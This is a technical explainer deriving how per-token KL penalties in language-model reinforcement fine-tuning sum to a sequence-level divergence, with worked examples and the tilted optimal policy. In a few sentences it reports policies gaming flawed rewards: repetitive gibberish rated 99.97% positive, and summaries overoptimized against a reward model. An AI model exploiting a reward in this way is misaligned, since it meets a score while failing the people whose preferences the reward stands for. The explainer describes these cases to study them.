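# Per-token KL penalties in language-model reinforcement fine-tuning and their sequence-level meaning

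## The KL penalty in reinforcement fine-tuning of a language model

Reinforcement fine-tuning comes after a language model has learned to write from large amounts of text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. Optimizing only for reward can move the model far from ordinary language. Many recipes therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from a frozen reference copy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took this idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues and combined it with a reward learned from human judgments.

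The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually of the model the policy started from. That starting model has often already had supervised training on example responses.

### How a language model gives a response a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes a stop token, and the response ends when the program draws it.

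The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and the last token, $y_T$, is the stop token. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to "Yes" as the first token, 0.5 to a full stop after it, and 0.9 to the stop token after that. The response "Yes." then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The factor for the stop token has to be there, because "Yes." as a complete answer and "Yes." as the opening of a longer answer are different events.

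These products form a probability distribution only if they add up to one over all finite responses. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples where they do not. In one, a model with two symbols can never stop once it has written the symbol b, so its finite strings have a total probability of 1/3 and infinite strings have the rest. This can happen even if the model has a positive chance of stopping at every step. If that chance shrinks as $1/(e^t+1)$, the finite strings have a total probability of only about 0.70. Du and colleagues also prove that for transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and its successors, the probabilities of all finite strings always add up to one, so these models do define a distribution over whole responses.

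### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a network $r(x,y)$ to predict the choice. The training maximizes the average of

$$\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

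where $y_b$ is the continuation that the person picked. Under this model a continuation that scores one unit higher than another is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be the favourite. The reward model scores a complete response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, the policy gets no reward at all for the tokens along the way.

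For some tasks, a program can check the response directly instead. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, the program can extract the final answer, compare it with the correct one, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This setting is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant way to improve the reasoning of language models.

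### From rewards to parameter updates

An optimizer cannot differentiate through a random draw, so the usual way of training a neural network breaks down at the sampling step. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the log-probability of the sampled tokens instead. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the standard estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it, is

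$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over sampled tokens, and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much the outcome exceeded a baseline expectation. A step along this gradient makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. If four responses to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline is their mean, the correct responses have advantage +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Every token in a correct response gets the same advantage of +0.5, including tokens that had nothing to do with getting the answer right.

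Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value at sampling time. Its baseline usually comes from a value function, another network that learns to predict the reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper's experiments). Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

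The clipping in both algorithms limits how far the policy moves in one update. Schulman and colleagues also tried limiting this movement with a KL penalty between the policies before and after an update. On simulated robotics tasks, the penalty's best setting reached an average normalized score of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. With either method, many small updates can still add up to a large departure from the starting model. The penalty against the reference model limits this cumulative departure.

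### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of $\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $P$. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

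$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

The first line, which averages under the policy, is the reverse KL, and the second is the forward KL. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A single log-ratio can still be negative. In the reverse direction, it is +0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no".

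The reverse and forward KL can differ greatly because the reverse KL averages over the policy's responses and the forward KL averages over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.99 and "no" with probability 0.01. A policy that never answers "no" has a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats, because a response that the policy never produces adds nothing to the average, but its forward KL is infinite. A policy that answers "no" half the time has a reverse KL of 1.61 nats and a forward KL of 0.64 nats. The reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy lightly for dropping some of the reference model's responses and heavily for often producing responses that the reference model rarely would. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

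Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the reverse direction. This is convenient in practice because the average is over the policy's own responses, which training already generates.

### The regularized objective

The policy is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

averaged over the prompts $x$ in the training set. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward given up per nat of divergence.

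The reference model in the earlier example gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. SuppSuppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the untrained policy scores 0.5, and a policy that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.72. A policy that always answers "yes" has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.65, which is worse than answering "yes" 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.04$ the order reverses, and the policy that always answers "yes" scores 0.97 against 0.89. How much variety the penalty preserves therefore depends on how $\beta$ compares with the differences in reward.

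### Reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues showed that the penalty helps keep text fluent. They trained a policy without it to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy produced nearly the same string of exclamation marks and repeated adverbs for every passage, and the classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs, made the gibberish only slightly more varied, because the bonus did not keep the policy close to the reference model. In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent.

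"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a bug which shows that a KL penalty can keep text fluent without making it good. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward low ratings while keeping it close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, in good English.

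A second argument concerns diversity. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so it is a separate problem from errors in the reward. The penalty works against it, as one can see by splitting the term for a single response:

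$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The first part favours text that is probable under the reference model. The second favours text that is improbable under the policy, and on average it is an entropy bonus.

Recent papers differ on whether to use the penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, reports that in a run without the penalty the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, after which accuracy levelled off. With a small penalty early in training, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy improved for longer. *AgentMath* (2025), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty to make exploration easier. Both choices are consistent with the objective, because the penalty preserves variety where the reference model has it but also discourages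 responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, which on a hard problem may include the correct one. The *ReToolSQL* result comes from one model on one kind of task, so it does not settle whether the penalty helps in general.

Textbooks usually justify the KL penalty first by the flaws in the reward model, which learns from a limited range of text and scores unreliably outside it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured this effect by training several policies against one reward model with different values of $\beta$ and asking people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The same project found that a later reward model was biased towards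 longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors on that text.

An exact check of a final answer has no learned errors of this sort, so this last reason is much weaker for mathematics and similar tasks. Shah and colleagues also mention the risk that a policy loses abilities it had before fine-tuning, a reason that still applies when the reward is an exact check.

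### Penalty in the reward and penalty in the loss

A training program cannot compute the KL term of the objective exactly. The continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments were only 24 tokens long, yet with a vocabulary of 50,257 there are about $10^{113}$ of them. What the program has is the probability that each model gives to each token of the responses it has sampled. The common arrangement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over the tokens. At token $t$ the penalty is

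$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the policy gave the sampled token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gave it 0.5, the log-ratio is 0.59, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.059. This penalty uses only the sampled token's log-ratio, whereas the per-token KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions averages such log-ratios over the whole vocabulary.

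When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats 0.059 as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward, so the penalty affects the parameters only through the advantage, like any other part of the reward. When the penalty is in the loss, the program leaves the reward unchanged, adds an estimate of the KL to the loss function, and differentiates that estimate directly with respect to the parameters. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty in the reward as the standard approach with PPO, and puts the penalty in the loss for GRPO because this keeps the advantage calculation simple. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the two procedures are different even when both start from the same log-probabilities.

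In either place, the program computes the penalty one token at a time. But the reward scores the whole response, and the objective contains a divergence between distributions over whole responses, which the per-token penalties sum to on average. What, then, does a per-token penalty constrain about whole responses?

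## Proof that per-token penalties sum to one divergence over whole responses

The per-token penalties in a response sum, on average, to exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The proof relies on writing a response's probability as a product of conditional token probabilities and on handling the end of the response carefully.

### From a product of probabilities to a sum of penalties

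Fix a prompt $x$ and let the policy write a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the last of which is the stop token. Each model's probability for $y$ is a product over those tokens, so the ratio of the two probabilities is a product of per-token ratios. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

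The penalty at token $t$ is $\beta \ell_t$, so the penalties on this response add up to $\beta$ times the left-hand side. This holds for each response, before any averaging.

The average of the left-hand side over the policy's responses is the reverse KL, by definition. For the right-hand side, take one position $t$ and hold the prefix $y_{<t}$ fixed. The program draws the next token from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, so the average of $\ell_t$ over that draw is

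$$D(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the per-token KL at that prefix, and it is never negative. Averaging over the prefixes as well gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(y_{<t})\right].$$

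Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, prove it in the equivalent form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{h} \pi(h \mid x)\, D(h),$$

where $h$ runs over all unfinished prefixes, including the empty one, and $\pi(h \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy's response begins with $h$. These weights do not add up to one. A response that begins with "The cat" also begins with "The" and counts towards both, and over all prefixes the weights add up to the mean response length.

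Because the weights come from the policy, an early token affects the total both through its own log-ratio and by determining which prefixes the model reaches later, where the per-token KL may be large or small. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a loss built from separate per-token terms leaves out the influence on later prefixes, even if the gradient of each term is correct.

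### The stop token and the random length

The number of terms in the sum is itself random, because $T$ depends on the tokens the program happens to draw. The averaging step is still valid, because the prefix $y_{<t}$ alone settles whether there is a token at position $t$. If the prefix contains no stop token, the program draws another token, and otherwise it has already finished. With $\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}$ equal to 1 if the response reaches position $t$ and 0 if it does not,

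$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}\, \ell_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}\, D(y_{<t})\right].$$

A random time of this kind is called a stopping time. The sum includes the position $t = T$, so the stop token contributes a log-ratio like any other token. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reaches the same result by extending every response infinitely past its stop token. At each extra position, both models give probability 1 to another stop token, so the position adds $\log 1 = 0$.

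The first equality above rearranges an infinite sum of positive and negative terms, which is safe only if the positive and negative parts are not both infinite. Malagutti and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the cross-entropy, the policy's average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is finite. For transformers of fixed depth, the condition follows from Du and colleagues' argument that such models always stop. Such a model's internal values stay bounded however long the text is, so both models give every token a probability of at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Each log-ratio is then at most $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in size, and the mean length is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so the average total is finite.

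A policy that is certain to stop eventually can still have an infinite divergence over whole responses. Du and colleagues describe a recurrent network that, once it reaches position $t$, stops there with probability $1/(t+1)$. It always stops eventually, but its chance of running past position $t$ is also $1/(t+1)$, and these chances sum to an infinite mean length. If a policy stopped this way, a per-token KL of only 0.001 nats at every position would make that divergence infinite. Training programs rule this case out by capping the length of a response.

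### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the base model begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. The response ends after A. After B, the model writes C with probability 0.9 or D with probability 0.1, and then the response ends. The three possible responses, A, BC and BD, have probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05.

The trained policy gives A, BC and BD probabilities 0.379, 0.341 and 0.280. This is the tilted distribution when only BD earns a reward and that reward is $2\beta$. The policy therefore writes B first with probability 0.621, then C with probability 0.549 or D with probability 0.451. Both models always stop after A, C or D, so the stop token adds no penalty.

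At the first token the per-token KL is

$$0.379 \log\frac{0.379}{0.5} + 0.621 \log\frac{0.621}{0.5} \approx 0.030 \text{ nats}.$$

After B it is

$$0.549 \log\frac{0.549}{0.9} + 0.451 \log\frac{0.451}{0.1} \approx 0.408 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy reaches this prefix with probability 0.621, so the second token contributes 0.253 nats and the total is 0.283. Counting over whole responses gives the same number:

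$$0.379 \log\frac{0.379}{0.5} + 0.341 \log\frac{0.341}{0.45} + 0.280 \log\frac{0.280}{0.05} \approx 0.283 \text{ nats}.$$

For a single response, however, people use "the KL" for two different numbers, the sampled log-ratio, which is the sum of the $\ell_t$, and the sum of the exact per-token KLs at the prefixes along the response.

| Response | Probability under policy | Sampled log-ratio | Sum of exact per-token KLs |
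|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.379 | −0.277 | 0.030 |
| BC | 0.341 | −0.277 | 0.437 |
| BD | 0.280 | 1.723 | 0.437 |
| Average under policy | | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The sampled log-ratio is negative for A and BC, which together make up 72% of the policy's responses. A negative value means only that the policy makes the response less likely than the base model does, so it doesn't indicate a bug. The sum of exact per-token KLs can't be negative, but it is the same for BC and BD because it depends only on the prefixes, not on the last token. The divergence between the two models is the average of either column, not the value for any single response.

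Amini and colleagues measured both quantities on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Across 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, both averaged 6.76 nats, but the exact sums varied less.

The chain rule does not determine how the total is spread across positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, using the fine-tuned models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distributions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The team measured them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds $\log 2$, so its figures show where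 the distributions differ but do not sum to a sequence-level KL.

### Prefixes from another policy

The chain rule requires prefixes sampled from the policy itself. In PPO and GRPO, after the first gradient step on each batch, the responses being trained on come from an older policy. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that GRPO's penalty against the reference model applies no correction for this, because the older policy is close to the current one in the setting GRPO was designed for.

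In an extreme case, the responses in the example still come from the base model while the program evaluates the trained policy. The sampled log-ratio then averages −0.177 nats, which is minus the forward KL. A common fix is to multiply each token's term by an importance ratio, the current policy's probability for the token divided by the sampling policy's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does this with the k3 estimator, one of the formulas that estimate KL from sampled tokens, and calls the result unbiased. It is unbiased for the per-token KL at the prefixes in the batch. However, the ratio corrects for the next token but not for the distribution of prefixes, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says of a similar ratio. In the example, the corrected sum is 0.030 + 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.233, because the base model reaches B only half the time.

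To recover 0.283, the program has to weight each response by the ratio of the whole response's probabilities under the two policies, as Amini and colleagues do. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if every token's ratio is 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. Shah and colleagues say the high variance of such weights makes them difficult to use on long sequences. In practice, the choice is between accepting a bias, which is small if the two policies are close, and using a very noisy correction.

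Even a program that takes only one step per batch has a mild form of this problem. Many systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and numerical differences between them give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* describes the effect as worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network, because a tiny numerical change can alter the selection. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports a KL between trainer and sampler on the order of $10^{-3}$ in its experiments.

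A related error mixes the two directions of the divergence. The forward KL over responses is also a sum of per-token KLs, but these are averaged over prefixes from the reference model. In the example, the sum is 0.177. Averaging the forward per-token KLs over prefixes from the policy instead gives a sum of 0.213, which is neither the forward nor the reverse KL over responses. Tang and Munos show that the gradient of a widely used loss mixes the directions in this way.

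### Discounting

Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. When the reward includes the penalty, as in PPO, discounting also shrinks the penalties on later tokens. In the example, $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces the total penalty from 0.283 to 0.030 + 0.9 × 0.253 ≈ 0.257.

Discounting has a larger effect on long responses than on the two-token example. If a response has 1,000 tokens with the same per-token KL and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum is only about 100 times the per-token KL, instead of 1,000 times. At the first token, the reward at the end is discounted even more, to about 0.00004 of its value. The tradeoff between reward and divergence therefore depends on a token's position in the response, and no single $\beta$ describes it. The discounted sum equals the divergence over whole responses only when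 $\gamma = 1$. Dividing the sum by the response's length also breaks this equality.

PPO also has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much the advantage relies on actual later rewards rather than the value function's prediction of them. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage contains the sum of all later penalties. At smaller $\lambda$, predictions replace part of that sum, and their errors distort it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found PPO highly sensitive to $\lambda$ on mathematics problems, with a large improvement at $\lambda = 1$. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that the KL total caused the improvement.

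### A maximum length

If the program cuts every response off after $N$ tokens, the sum contains only the first $N$ terms of the chain rule. The missing terms are never negative, so leaving them out can only lower the result. In the example, a cap of one token gives 0.030 instead of 0.283.

Leaving out the terms after the first $N$ is an error only if the intended divergence is between the uncapped models, and training provides no information about how those behave beyond $N$ tokens. The first $N$ terms sum exactly to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses capped at $N$ tokens, where a cut-off text is a possible outcome alongside the complete responses. The responses sampled in training have the same cap.

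Discarding the cut-off responses is worse. With a cap of one token, only A would survive, and the average log-ratio would be −0.277.

### Altered temperature and top-p sampling

The equality fails if a program samples tokens from an altered distribution but computes log-ratios from the model's original one. Sampling programs often alter the distribution, for example with temperature or top-p sampling. A temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$, drops the rest and rescales.

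At temperature 0.5, the average log-ratio in the example rises from 0.283 to 0.310, while the actual KL between the altered sampler and the base model is 0.339. Top-p sampling can distort the average more. With $p = 0.6$ the sampler never writes A, and the average log-ratio is 0.624. With $p = 0.5$ it always writes BC, so the log-ratio is always −0.277, although the sampler's actual KL from the base model is 0.799. Depending on the sampling settings, the same policy can therefore appear very far from the base model or have a negative estimated KL, which is impossible for a true KL.

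Importance ratios can't fully correct this, because tokens outside the kept set never appear in the samples. *Stale but Stable* gives two remedies. The trainer can apply the sampler's restriction when it computes probabilities, or the sampler can draw from the full distribution at temperature 1, as in the paper's experiments. If both models are restricted independently, the KL between them can be infinite. This happens in the example at $p = 0.9$, because the base model drops D after B and the trained policy keeps it. *Sparse but Critical* gives the possibility of an infinite KL as one reason for using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

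*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclose how they sample during training, 7 train with an altered sampler and no correction. This mismatch affects the policy's entropy as well as the measured KL. In single runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model cited in the paper, entropy ended at 3.63 with uncorrected truncation, 0.69 with no top-p truncation, and 0.54 when the trainer rescaled its probabilities to match.

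### A missing stop token

Code that leaves the stop token out of the sum omits part of the difference between the two models. Suppose that at every position a model either stops or writes one more word, and that both models give the same probabilities for which word comes next if they continue. The base model stops with probability 0.1 and the policy with probability 0.05, so the mean length, counting the stop token, rises from 10 to 20 tokens. Each word adds $\log(0.95/0.90) \approx 0.054$ to the log-ratio, so the 19 words in an average response from the policy contribute 1.03 nats. The stop token contributes $\log(0.05/0.10) \approx -0.69$ nats. The KL is the sum of both, 0.33 nats, and leaving out the stop token would make it about three times as large.

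The incomplete sum, over words alone, also has its minimum in the wrong place. Among policies with a constant chance of stopping, it reaches its minimum of −0.61 nats when that chance is about 0.4, rather than the base model's 0.1. Minimizing this sum with no reward would shorten the average response from 10 tokens to about 2.5.

### Tool outputs in multi-turn tasks

A model that works as an agent writes a command, receives the output of a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and writes again. The transcript then contains tokens that the model did not write. Let $a_k$ be the model's text in turn $k$, $o_k$ the tool's output after it, and $h_k$ everything before $a_k$. The probability of a transcript under the policy is

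$$\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k),$$

where $P$ describes the environment. Under the reference model it is the same product with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi$. If the environment responds to the same transcript in the same way whichever model wrote it, the factors $P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$ are equal and cancel in the ratio:

$$\log \frac{\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)}{\prod_k \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)} = \sum_k \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

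The cancellation holds even if the tool is stochastic and $P$ is unknown. Only the log-ratios of the tool's own tokens drop out. The tool's outputs still affect the penalties on the model's later tokens, because they are part of the prefixes on which those tokens are conditioned.

A program that doesn't exclude the tool's tokens also compares how well the two models predict the tool, which has no bearing on what they do. Suppose a tool writes the second token of the example, choosing C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, while the two models keep their old probabilities only as predictions. The models now differ only in how often they write B, and the KL is 0.030 nats. Including the tool's token in the sampled log-ratio gives an average of −0.153 nats, and including it as an exact per-token KL gives 0.283 nats.

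The factors do not cancel if the environment differs between the two models. For example, if the reference model's transcripts come from an older version of a search engine, the divergence between transcripts also includes the difference between the two versions, so the policy's own tokens no longer account for all of it.

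## Derivation of the optimal policy: the base model reweighted by exponentiated reward

By the chain rule, the per-token penalties amount to one divergence between distributions over whole responses. Finding the best policy for a prompt $x$ is therefore a problem about whole responses, and it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

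This is the tilted distribution. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the partition function $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. $Z$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is finite whenever the rewards have an upper bound.

### Rewriting the objective

Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

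Substituting this into the regularized objective, which we can call $J(\pi)$, makes the reference model cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive for every other distribution. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and its score is $\beta \log Z$. A neural network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that, by the same identity, the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

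Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

The derivation requires the full sum of the per-token penalties. Dividing that sum by the response's length, or differentiating the k3 estimator in the loss, changes the optimum.

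### The optimum in the three-response example

In the earlier example, the base model gives A, BC and BD probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Let BD earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. The factor for BD is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so

$$Z = 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.05 \times 7.39 \approx 1.319.$$

Dividing by $Z$ gives 0.379, 0.341 and 0.280, the same policy as in the earlier calculations. Its expected reward is 0.280 and its KL is 0.283, so its objective value is 0.280 − 0.5 × 0.283 ≈ 0.139, which equals $\beta \log Z$.

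The identity also gives the score of any other policy. The base model has no KL penalty, so its score is its expected reward, 0.05. This is below the optimum by 0.089, which is $\beta$ times the 0.177 nats of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A policy that always writes BD gets the full reward but has a KL of $\log 20 \approx 3.00$ nats, so it scores about −0.50, far below the base model.

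### Next-token probabilities and the soft value

A language model chooses tokens, not whole responses, so it helps to know what $\pi^*$ does at each token. Define the soft value of a prefix $h$ as

$$V(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, h)}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the reference model's ways of completing $h$. The soft value of the empty prefix is $\beta \log Z$, and that of a complete response is its reward.

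The probability that a response from $\pi^*$ begins with $h$ is the sum of $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ over all such responses, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)\, e^{V(h)/\beta} / Z$. Dividing this expression for the prefix $hv$, which is $h$ followed by the token $v$, by the expression for $h$ gives

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, h)\, \exp\left(\frac{V(hv) - V(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

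The optimal policy multiplies a token's reference probability by a factor greater than one if the token raises the soft value, and less than one if the token lowers it.

In the example, the soft value is 0.139 at the start. After B it is $0.5 \log(0.9 + 0.1 \times 7.39) \approx 0.247$, and after A it is 0. The probability of B is therefore $0.5\, e^{(0.247-0.139)/0.5} \approx 0.621$. After B, the probability of D is $0.1\, e^{(1-0.247)/0.5} \approx 0.451$.

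The soft value of B is higher than the base model's average reward after B, 0.1, because a policy that reaches B can shift probability towards D. It is lower than the optimal policy's average reward there, 0.451, because shifting that probability incurs a penalty of $0.5 \times 0.408 = 0.204$. Subtracting this penalty from 0.451 gives the soft value, 0.247. In general, the soft value of a prefix is the highest average reward, net of all later penalties, that a policy can achieve from that prefix.

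A policy that chooses each token only by its immediate reward and penalty does not reach this optimum. Neither A nor B earns a reward at the first token, so the policy leaves both probabilities at 0.5 to avoid the penalty. It still makes the right choice after B, where the next token can earn the reward. Its score is 0.124, compared with 0.139 for the optimum.

The opposite mistake is to credit the first token with the later reward but not the later penalty. B then appears to be worth 0.451 instead of 0.247. The policy generates B too often, with probability 0.711, and scores 0.130.

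### Large and small penalty coefficients

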